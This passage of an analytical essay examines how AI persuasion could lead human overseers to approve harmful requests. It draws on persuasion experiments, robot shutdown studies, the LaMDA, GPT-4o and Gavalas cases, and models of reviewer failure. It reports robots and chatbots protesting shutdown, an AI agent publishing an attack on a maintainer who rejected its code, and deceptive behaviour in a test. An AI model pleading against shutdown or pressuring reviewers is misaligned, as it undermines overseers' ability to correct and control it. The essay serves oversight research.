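The main objection to all this is that people outside an experiment rarely sit down and let a chatbot try to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot and then a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

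Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If attitudes follow a bell curve, hidden persuasion would move the median person in the unpersuaded group to about the 51st percentile, and the open conversation to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument.

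Kalla co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that seven leading models, taken together, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The third group in the field experiment also showed the persuasive effect usually found in the laboratory. The experiment's new finding is that this effect almost disappears when the AI has to wait for the topic to come up and hide that it is trying to persuade.

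The experiment combines two separate obstacles. A chatbot may have little chance to argue about an economic policy with somebody who mostly wants recipes and help with emails. Hiding its aim may also weaken its argument when it does get the chance, presumably because it can't press its case as hard without looking like a persuader. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) offers some evidence of this weakening. When a shopping assistant promoted sponsored products without restrictions, about 61% of participants chose one. When the researchers told it to hide its persuasive intent, the figure fell to 40.7%.

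Being open about the aim doesn't in itself seem to make an AI more persuasive. In the same experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the assistant would promote some products changed the result only slightly, to 55.5%, a difference that could be chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which a chatbot argued for policies with 1,500 people in the UK, and disclosing its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The open conversation in Kalla's experiment therefore probably worked so well, despite people knowing the AI's aim, because the AI could argue at length about a single subject.

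### Whether laboratory effects reach the outside world

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, we would have noticed by now. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. The foreign influence operations that OpenAI described in its first report on the subject hardly reached anyone. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them.

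The evidence about advertisements is weak, because an AI-generated advertisement isn't a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The 1.7% figure is much more useful because it can be used to estimate a campaign's average effect on the people it contacts, which is the share who engage multiplied by the effect on those who do. If 1.7% of voters reply, and a conversation moves each of them by 13 points, the average shift is 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points, so an AI can have very little effect on an election even if it outperforms champion debaters in an experiment.

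Simon makes the same point about attention, which he considers harder to get than persuasion. Participants in experiments have agreed to take part, are paid, and have nothing else to do for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that these conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes a study of elections that found larger effects. Voters talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved towards Harris by almost four points, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump one moved towards Trump by more than two. Shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. The voters were facing real elections, but the researchers had arranged the conversations.

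Linch points to an experiment outside the laboratory, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better at this than about 98% of the forum's human users. Some of them invented personal histories, including traumatic ones, to support their arguments. Many people criticised the study as unethical, but Linch thinks this makes it more realistic, because an AI used for harmful persuasion wouldn't follow a research ethics code either. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how persuasive a dishonest AI could be. But people who post on that forum have asked for an argument, so the experiment tests little more than a laboratory study does whether an AI can get people to listen.

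Overall, Linch estimates that AI's skill at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and influencing crowds, is somewhere between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. This doesn't contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested only one of those skills. Experiments also take time to publish, so the results usually describe models that developers have since replaced.

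The sceptics seem right about elections so far. But their argument depends almost entirely on people being free to ignore the AI, so it barely applies to someone who has to listen.

### An overseer's conversation

Overseers have to read what the AI writes. An engineer needs some account of what an agent's change does in order to review it, and a safety group has to read the case for a release before approving it. The conversation is about whatever the AI is trying to get approved, and the AI openly argues for it, often in long messages full of technical claims. In these respects, an overseer's conversation is much more like the open conversation in Kalla's experiment than the eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

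The hidden condition does resemble another part of an overseer's work, since someone who uses an agent every day for coding might occasionally come across a remark about how safe such agents are. Kalla's result suggests that occasional remarks like that would change the overseer's views very little. But the participants in that experiment already had a view on the policy, while an overseer has to decide many questions they have never considered, such as whether to change a particular access rule, and so has no existing opinion to defend.

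Overseers also differ from the participants in the policy experiments in ways that should protect them. They know more about the subject, can run the code or ask a colleague, and could lose their jobs over a mistake. The participants had no such means of checking and lost nothing if they were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. That difference is small, but knowing a fair amount about UK policy is not the same as being an expert.

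The conspiracy experiments give a better idea of who is hard to persuade. For each participant, Costello and colleagues estimated the gap between their belief after hearing the case for a theory and their belief after hearing the case against it. The gap was 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter of participants and still considerable, at 17.5 points, in the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while frequent users of AI were harder to move and more educated people were slightly more resistant. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also links susceptibility to trust in language models. Most overseers are presumably educated and use AI often, which should make them harder to persuade, but many will also trust it because it is usually right.

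All these figures are average shifts in opinion, but a gatekeeper makes a yes-or-no decision, so they don't translate directly into a number of wrong approvals. No one has yet run the standard experiment on trained overseers with real work to approve.

The closest evidence comes from Boston Consulting Group employees who used a language model on a business case. They were professionals trying to check an AI's answer, not members of the public chatting about politics. MIT Sloan reports that when they challenged the model's suggestions, it repeated its position, and it defended its original answer more strongly the more they pushed. The consultants conscientiously argued back, which Tomaino's participants did too little. But they directed their questions to the system whose answer they doubted, so each question produced another argument for that answer.

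## People who act for an AI

A gatekeeper can fully understand a change and approve it because she has taken the agent's side, like the hospital engineer who knowingly let the agent have the patient records. The consultants who argued with a language model, by contrast, wanted to know whether it was right.

Nobody seems to have tested whether trained overseers would act for an AI, but researchers have asked people to switch off robots that objected, and watched whether students would let a robot through a locked door. People have also acted on behalf of a chatbot in several well-known cases. These cases are harder to interpret than the experiments because people bring their own beliefs and troubles to a chatbot, and often only one side has described what the chatbot contributed.

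### Switching off a robot that objects

The early experiments used simple robots that a hidden person controlled. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind with the iCat, a small desktop robot with a movable face. The robot suggested clever moves to some players and poor ones to others, and its manner was either considerate or pushy. After eight minutes, the experimenter told the player over a walkie-talkie to switch it off. The players knew that this would erase the robot's memory and personality forever, and the robot begged them not to.

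All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average with the clever, considerate robot and 11.8 seconds with the poor, pushy one. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people see a robot as more alive when it is intelligent and agreeable. But only eight people met the first robot and eleven the second, and the researchers urged great care with the results. Some players may also have waited because they were curious about what the robot would do next. Although nobody refused, the sample was so small that the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%.

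In a later experiment, some people did leave the robot on. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, analysed data from 85 people, nearly all of them students, who spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot protested to 43 of them and said it was afraid, and 13 of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no protest. The difference is 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 13 to 43).

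The researchers asked the 14 people why they had left the robot on. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Some gave more than one reason, and a few reasons had nothing to do with sympathy. Two people wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

The robot's earlier friendliness made no significant difference to whether participants switched it off. It had joked and talked about its tastes with some of them and stuck to the task with others. Among those who switched off a protesting robot, people who had met the businesslike version hesitated longer, at 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden show of fear clashed with these people's impression of the robot as a machine. This could matter for gatekeepers, because most of the agents they supervise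 are businesslike. However, times among people who had met the businesslike robot varied so much that a few very slow people may account for the difference.

The two experiments may have had such different results because the instructions differed. Bartneck's players were told to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann's participants were given the option, which they rated on average about halfway between a request and a free choice. The robots and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the instructions were the reason, an operator would be more likely to stop a misbehaving system under a rule that specifies when to stop it than under one that leaves the choice open.

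People's attitudes to robots also seem to matter. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react when a robot shuts down, summarises an experiment by Őrsi and colleagues (2024) in which people who felt positively about robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on. In Horstmann's experiment, the protest made people who liked technology hesitate longer, but it did not detectably change how long people with strongly negative attitudes to robots hesitated. Engineers who work on AI are presumably more like the first group than the second.

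Leaving Nao running for a few more minutes harmed nobody, so the participants had no strong reason to refuse its request. But an operator who sees a system breaking into other people's computers has a very good reason to stop it. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to what people would do in an emergency. They are a better guide to what people would do when the danger is uncertain and the system's distress seems real.

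### A robot at the dormitory door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing real gatekeeping. Outside two Harvard dormitories, a hidden operator had a wheeled robot ask people to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to admit strangers, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents. The robot carried a camera and had no way to prove it was allowed inside.

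| What the robot was doing | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asking to come in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asking to come in with a box of cookies, as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |
| Asking to go out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

Groups were much more likely than individuals to admit the plain robot, at 71% compared with 19%. Part of the reason may be that a group needs only one member who is willing to hold the door. If each person would do so with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people does is

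1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 3/16 and the average group of about 2.4 people, this comes to 40%. The actual rate for groups was much higher, which suggests that company also made people more willing. Booth and colleagues think group members may have felt reassured by one another and kept their doubts to themselves. People were not randomly assigned to groups, so another possible explanation is that groups of friends coming home in the evening were in a more playful mood.

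If every reviewer must approve a request, an AI can't get it through by finding one willing person. But each reviewer might still take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A cover story made the biggest difference to people who were alone. They admitted the robot 76% of the time when it appeared to be delivering cookies for a fictional start-up. Many who met the robot without this cover story said they couldn't tell what it was for. An agent's request to its user nearly always has an obvious purpose, so the delivery robot is probably the better comparison.

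In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. The researchers suggest that people assumed somebody else would deal with the danger, as bystanders in emergencies often do. But the count includes people who first mentioned a bomb in the interview afterwards, when asked about their concerns, and some of them may not have thought of it at the door.

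Helping the robot seems to depend little on seeing a mind in it. Believing it was autonomous rather than remotely controlled had no detectable effect on whether people helped, although those who said they trusted autonomous systems more were more likely to help. One participant let it in only to share the video. A member of one group asked the robot whether it had an access card, and the group let it in without getting an answer. Holding a door open is also a strong habit. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, so people were at least as careless about letting in other people.

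People may be more careful when a robot asks for something they can't undo. Booth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Salem and colleagues, in which a home robot asked visitors to do odd things, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot. The visitors were less likely to do things they couldn't reverse, and none breached anybody's digital privacy at the robot's request.

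### The engineer who found LaMDA a lawyer

Blake Lemoine had the job most like a gatekeeper's of anyone known to have acted for an AI. In 2021 he was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, testing whether the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA would produce discriminatory or hateful language. He also talked to it about religion and personhood, and concluded that it was sentient.

According to The Washington Post, which broke the story in June 2022, Lemoine took his evidence to Google's managers, who investigated and rejected his claims. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct by Google. The company suspended him for breaking its confidentiality policy, and he published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google dismissed him in July.

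In the transcript, LaMDA describes feelings, says it is a person and expresses a fear of being switched off. But Lemoine and a colleague had assembled the transcript from several sessions, and an early question assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that it was telling her what she wanted to hear, which could also explain what it had told him. Lemoine also said that LaMDA had asked him for the lawyer, but the only evidence for this is his account.

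The beliefs he brought to the tests probably mattered too. Lemoine was an ordained priest as well as an engineer, and told the Post that he reached his conclusion as a priest and then tried to support it with experiments. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. So LaMDA's answers alone weren't enough to persuade most people who saw them, though some may have had similar thoughts and kept quiet.

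*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that even people with technical expertise can take fluent talk about feelings and self-awareness for consciousness. Google had asked Lemoine to look for faults in LaMDA, but he became its advocate. He didn't copy the system or connect it to anything, and he apparently had no authority to release it. The others who examined his evidence disagreed, so his belief alone couldn't decide what happened to LaMDA.

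### The campaign for GPT-4o

Thousands of people who have no role in overseeing a company's models can also put pressure on it. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users valued for its warmth. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or companion, and others complained that OpenAI had disrupted their work without notice. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying customers would get GPT-4o back. He soon acknowledged that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake, and said that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

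The users liked GPT-4o's manner enough to campaign for it without needing its encouragement. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model that April because it was too sycophantic, but many people found the model unusually agreeable even without the update. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people could become attached to a friendly model while still believing that AI isn't conscious, so many of the protesters probably didn't think they were saving somebody's life.

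GPT-4o lasted another six months. OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to restore a popular product, and doing so wasn't a failure of containment. But withdrawing a model is one of the main things a developer can do if the model turns out to be dangerous. Customers who hadn't seen the evidence of danger, or didn't believe it, might then protest in the same way. The people making the decision would have to resist those customers and perhaps some of their colleagues, even if the model itself generated no arguments against its withdrawal.

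### How many users are strongly attached

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed signs of heightened emotional reliance on it, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI warned, because the conversations are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a figure of 0.1% even if nobody had the problem. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused these problems, since some of its users would have psychosis or mania anyway. And they don't count people who have acted for an AI, which most people who rely on a chatbot emotionally will never do. They still give a rough idea of how many people might be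 unusually receptive to a chatbot's requests, and even very rare cases can matter when many people work as gatekeepers.

Some of this attachment comes from how companies present their products. Peters points out that the makers of Replika advertise it as an empathetic friend that cares, while stating on their own site that it isn't sentient. He also discusses "AI psychosis", a popular term for cases where a chatbot reinforces or helps create a person's conviction that something imaginary is real.

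### The Gavalas lawsuit

The most serious allegations of this kind concern Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died in October 2025. His father sued Google the following March. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the suit's claim that Gavalas came to believe that Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. He allegedly went to the area armed with knives, looking for a humanoid robot and a truck he was supposed to intercept. The truck never appeared. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint alleges that Gemini had convinced him that he had been chosen to free it.

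If these allegations are true, Gavalas took a serious risk because he believed that an AI needed him to free it from a prison that existed only in their conversations. He had no access to Google's systems, and nothing he did at the airport could have released Gemini. None of the experiments could ethically test whether people would take such a risk for an AI.

Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that Gavalas apparently began by using Gemini for ordinary things like help with his writing, and that the suit describes a decline over about two months. The Miami Herald reports that his wife wanted a divorce, he was facing a criminal charge and the mortgage wasn't being paid. These facts suggest that he was under great strain, but they don't show what he already believed about AI or what he would have done without the chatbot.

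Google said that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence, and that the chatbot told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. It also said that AI models aren't perfect. Both sides' accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can say it is an AI in one message and continue the story in the next. In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's outputs aren't a suitable target for a product liability claim (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). This legal argument wouldn't settle what Gemini wrote. Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the complaint, which naturally presents the parts that support the plaintiff's case.

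A human reviewer at Google might also have served as a gatekeeper, but only for conversations that reached them. The family's lawyer told O'Brien that it wasn't clear whether anyone at Google had ever been alerted to the most alarming ones.

A man in this situation is not typical of professional overseers, who have colleagues and usually don't confide in the systems they check. But overseers also go through divorces and money troubles, and some of them probably talk about these after work with a chatbot, which may run on the same model they supervise.

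### Gatekeepers who refused

As with the AI-box games, refusals attract much less attention than releases. One exception involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a change meant to make part of the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions written by AI and had set aside simple tasks like this one for people who were learning. The agent then published an article attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated about his motives.

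Shambaugh didn't give in, and wrote publicly about the incident. The agent's article and the rejected code are both on record, so what the system did is better documented here than in the cases of Lemoine or Gavalas. The reason it wrote the article is less certain. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said they hadn't told it to, but outsiders can't easily check that.

Shambaugh may have found it easier to stand firm because he was applying a rule about who could contribute, so he didn't have to win an argument about whether the code was faster. He reported that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. He could probably live with that, but another maintainer who expected a similar attack after every refusal might start approving small changes to avoid it.

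A UK AI Security Institute test also went wrong in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI models showed "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviours, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).

Some people in the dormitory experiment refused too. One student who met the plain robot ran to fetch the security guard, which is what a gatekeeper should do when a request seems strange. The guard, who knew about the study, let them both in.

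### Whether helping an AI could be right

All of this assumes that a gatekeeper who acts for an AI has made a mistake, but helping the system might be right if it can suffer. Nobody can currently rule out that some AI system is or will be conscious, and a being that suffers has a moral claim on us whether or not its owner recognises it. Peters discusses a precautionary argument that wrongly denying a being's consciousness may do more harm than wrongly accepting it. We also tend to admire people who broke the rules to protect others whose suffering their society ignored. A gatekeeper who thinks an AI is in the same position could reasonably feel that following procedure would be cowardly.

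This argument needs a better answer than insisting that machines obviously can't feel anything. Models learn from human writing, so one could produce a moving request whether or not it felt anything. If the request is about equally likely in both cases, it should hardly change a gatekeeper's estimate of whether the model has feelings. Researchers had scripted the fearful protest that kept 13 people from switching Nao off.

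Granting the request also might not help. Access to patient records wouldn't relieve an agent's suffering, and a system running unsupervised may be no happier than one in a sandbox. If the worry is that switching a system off destroys it, developers can save a copy and decide later. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Ending a process on such a model is therefore much less final than what Bartneck's players thought they were doing to the iCat.

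The gatekeeper's main alternative is to raise the concern openly. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the system can suffer, *S* is the amount of suffering at stake, and *k* is the share of it that an open report would prevent. Let *C* be the expected harm from acting alone, such as the damage the system might do after its release. Even if acting alone would prevent all of the suffering and a report would cost nothing, acting alone is better only if

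*p* × *S* × (1 − *k*) > *C*

The median estimate of *p* among the AI researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed was 1%. At that value, if a report would prevent half of the suffering, *S* would have to be more than 200 times as large as *C*. Nobody knows how to measure *S* and *C* on one scale, so the formula can't decide a real case, but it shows why a small chance of great suffering isn't enough to justify a secret release. The gatekeeper has to show that releasing the system would do much more good than reporting the concern.

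The weak point in this reply is *k*. A company with a valuable product has an obvious reason to dismiss the idea that the product is suffering, and if nobody listens, a report prevents nothing. Lemoine might say this happened to him. The possibility is a good reason to give people somewhere to take such concerns outside the team that built the system. It is a weaker reason for acting alone, because the person who acts may be wrong about both the suffering and the danger.

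When each person can act alone, the decision also falls to whoever is easiest to convince. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If any one of twenty people can release a system on behalf of everyone, the person who does so will tend to be whoever most overestimates the case for it, even if all twenty are careful and well-meaning. They recommend that people in this position defer more to the group's judgement than they would if the choice were theirs alone.

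Lemoine was right to take his evidence to his managers first. Whether or not they judged it well, they could examine the transcripts and disagree with him. If he had been able to give LaMDA what he thought it wanted and had quietly done so, nobody else would have had the chance to review the evidence or object.

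## From average effects to the chance that a gate fails

Persuasion experiments mostly report average shifts, but a gate fails when one gatekeeper goes from refusing to approving. If Lemoine alone had controlled LaMDA's release, it wouldn't have mattered that Google knew of nobody else who shared his view. Applying the experiments to oversight therefore requires using the average shift to estimate the chance that a gate fails.

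### The threshold model

Suppose an AI asks for something that its gatekeeper ought to refuse, and that we could measure the gatekeeper's willingness to approve it on a scale from 0 to 100. The gatekeeper approves if willingness reaches a threshold, *T*. Willingness varies between people and from day to day, and in the simplest model it follows a bell curve with an average of *m* and a standard deviation, or spread, of *s*. If the AI's arguments raise everyone's willingness by a shift of *d*, the chance of a wrong approval is

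*P* = 1 − Φ((*T* − *m* − *d*)/*s*)

The fraction is the gap between the average gatekeeper and the threshold, measured in standard deviations. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below that point, so *P* is the share above it.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real gatekeepers, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If the threshold is 70, the average willingness is 20 and the spread is 15, then without any persuasion the average gatekeeper is 50 points, or 3.33 standard deviations, short of approving, and *P* is about 0.04%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparable persuasion studies find shifts of roughly 10 points. A 10-point shift would reduce the gap to 40 points and raise *P* to about 0.38%.

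The average gatekeeper is still far from approving, but wrong approvals are now nine times as common, an increase of only about a third of a percentage point. For a request that half of all gatekeepers would approve anyway, the same 10-point shift would raise approval to 75%.

Such rare failures are also hard to observe directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.04% to 0.38%, an experiment would need roughly 3,000 gatekeepers in each of two groups. Few organisations could recruit 6,000 trained overseers, which is the main reason to use a model even though it contains invented numbers.

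### Two hundred harmful requests

If a gate receives *n* harmful requests and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Over 200 requests, that chance is about 8% without persuasion and 54% with the 10-point shift.

Only harmful requests count towards the 200, so if one request in a thousand is harmful, it takes about 200,000 requests to reach that number. An engineer who answers sixty a day would need more than thirteen years, but a company with a thousand such engineers would need less than four working days. Frequent human checks are normal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

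The 54% also assumes that each decision is an independent draw from the curve. That would be right if the spread came entirely from tiredness, mood and other things that change daily, because every gatekeeper would then be at risk. If it came entirely from lasting differences between people, a gatekeeper who refused one such request would refuse them all, and the risk for a single gatekeeper would stay at 0.38% however many requests arrived. The organisation's problem would then be to avoid appointing the wrong person. The spread presumably comes from both. But when the requests go to a thousand different engineers, the risk is close to 54% either way, because the AI gets to try so many people.

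### How much the assumptions matter

The results depend heavily on the far end of the bell curve, where there is hardly any data. They also depend on the assumption that everyone shifts by the same amount. The table changes these two assumptions but keeps the same threshold, average willingness, spread and average shift. The logistic curve resembles a bell curve but has more people at the extremes.

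| Assumption | One request, no persuasion | One request, average shift of 10 | 200 requests, no persuasion | 200 requests, average shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, everyone shifts by 10 | 0.04% | 0.38% | 8% | 54% |
| Logistic curve, everyone shifts by 10 | 0.24% | 0.79% | 38% | 79% |
| Bell curve, half shift by 20 and half don't move | 0.04% | 1.2% | 8% | 90% |
| Bell curve, a quarter shift by 40 and the rest don't move | 0.04% | 6.3% | 8% | over 99.9% |

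With the logistic curve, the gate is much more likely to fail before any persuasion, but persuasion makes failure only about three times as likely, instead of nine. The ninefold increase therefore depends on the choice of curve and isn't a finding. Real extremes may not follow any smooth curve, because some people are unusual for reasons that don't apply to everyone else. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is already higher than the 0.04% failure rate in the first row.

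People clearly shift by different amounts, and this matters even more. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) tested a language model that argued against people's financial misconceptions. Participants who got arguments matched to their level of financial knowledge moved an average of 54.4 points towards the correct view, and those who got arguments below their level moved 28.7 points less. In the conspiracy experiments too, a minority moved by 40 points or more, which can't be seen from the average shift. An average shift of 10 points is therefore compatible with very different risks, and experimenters could help by reporting how many people moved a long way.

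An attitude scale may also be the wrong measure for estimating *d*. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition was uncorrelated with the effect on signing it. If approving a request is more like signing a petition than like rating one, a small effect on attitudes does little to show that the effect on approvals is also small.

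### Adding a second reviewer

One remedy is to require two people to approve. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is *P*². With *P* at 0.38%, that is about 0.0015%, or about 260 times lower than with one reviewer.

However, both reviewers may read the same misleading argument. A shared failure has one cause that makes several gatekeepers err together. Engineers know this as common-cause failure, which the nuclear agency IAEA defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. They often estimate it with the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failures into a shared part and an independent part. If a tenth of each reviewer's failures are shared, the chance that both fail is roughly

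0.1*P* + (0.9*P*)²

This comes to about 0.039%, nearly all of it from the first term. The second reviewer now cuts the risk about tenfold instead of 260-fold. Over 200 harmful requests, the chance that both reviewers wrongly approve at least one is 0.3% if they fail independently and 7.6% if a tenth of their failures are shared.

A third reviewer with the same weakness would add almost nothing, because the shared tenth would still get past all three. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems and show that adding auditors cannot reduce the risk below the shared part.

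The figure of a tenth is also illustrative, but it isn't extreme. In the threshold model, if the two reviewers' willingness to approve has a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer fails in about 9% of the cases where the first does. THERP, a standard method for predicting human error, has five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next, from zero to complete, as Yang and Park explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Under its equations, the chance that a second failure follows a first is at least 5% with low dependence and at least 14% with moderate dependence.

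Keeping the reviewers apart doesn't make their failures independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites the usual explanation, that some inputs are hard for everyone. A harmful change that looks exactly like a routine one will be hard for both reviewers to catch, even if they never speak. Reviewers who talk to each other may also reassure each other, as the groups at the Harvard dormitories seemed to.

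The second reviewer could also be another AI. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, so the systems often missed different errors. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up if every system could raise an objection. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. An agent's summary that leaves out a new access rule has the same kind of flaw, and adding reviewers who read only the summary might not help.

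This advantage could shrink. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable AI models tend to make more similar errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a result in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Pairing a person with an AI may not fully solve the problem either, since *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the mammogram lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

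### From study participants to overseers

An overseer differs from a typical study participant in ways that could change every number in the threshold model. Expertise should lower *m*, because an expert sees more reasons to refuse, and higher stakes should raise *T*. A warning that the AI may mislead could reduce *d*, but months of good advice from it could increase *d*. Because the formula adds *d* to *m*, an expert who starts 10 points less willing than a novice, but whom the AI can move 10 points further, is as likely to fail as the novice.

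The best direct evidence on experts comes from medicine, where researchers have given professionals wrong advice in their own field. The advice is usually a bare estimate or suggestion, and the doctors aren't guarding anything from the AI, so these studies measure deference more than persuasion.

The most encouraging study is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Early-stage residents were 77.3% accurate when the estimate was right, but only 45.3% accurate when it was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. But each group had only ten residents, so the results can't rule out a drop of about ten percentage points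 among the advanced ones.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, had much worse results. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced may have done so badly partly because the first ten suggestions gave them a reason to trust the system. The radiologists also had to interpret images, whereas the residents read written findings, which leave less room for doubt.

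Both studies suggest that experience helps, but the second shows that it can be far from enough. Given these results, a failure rate of 0.38% looks optimistic for difficult judgements. If the gatekeeper reads each request, that rate might be realistic for plainly outrageous ones.

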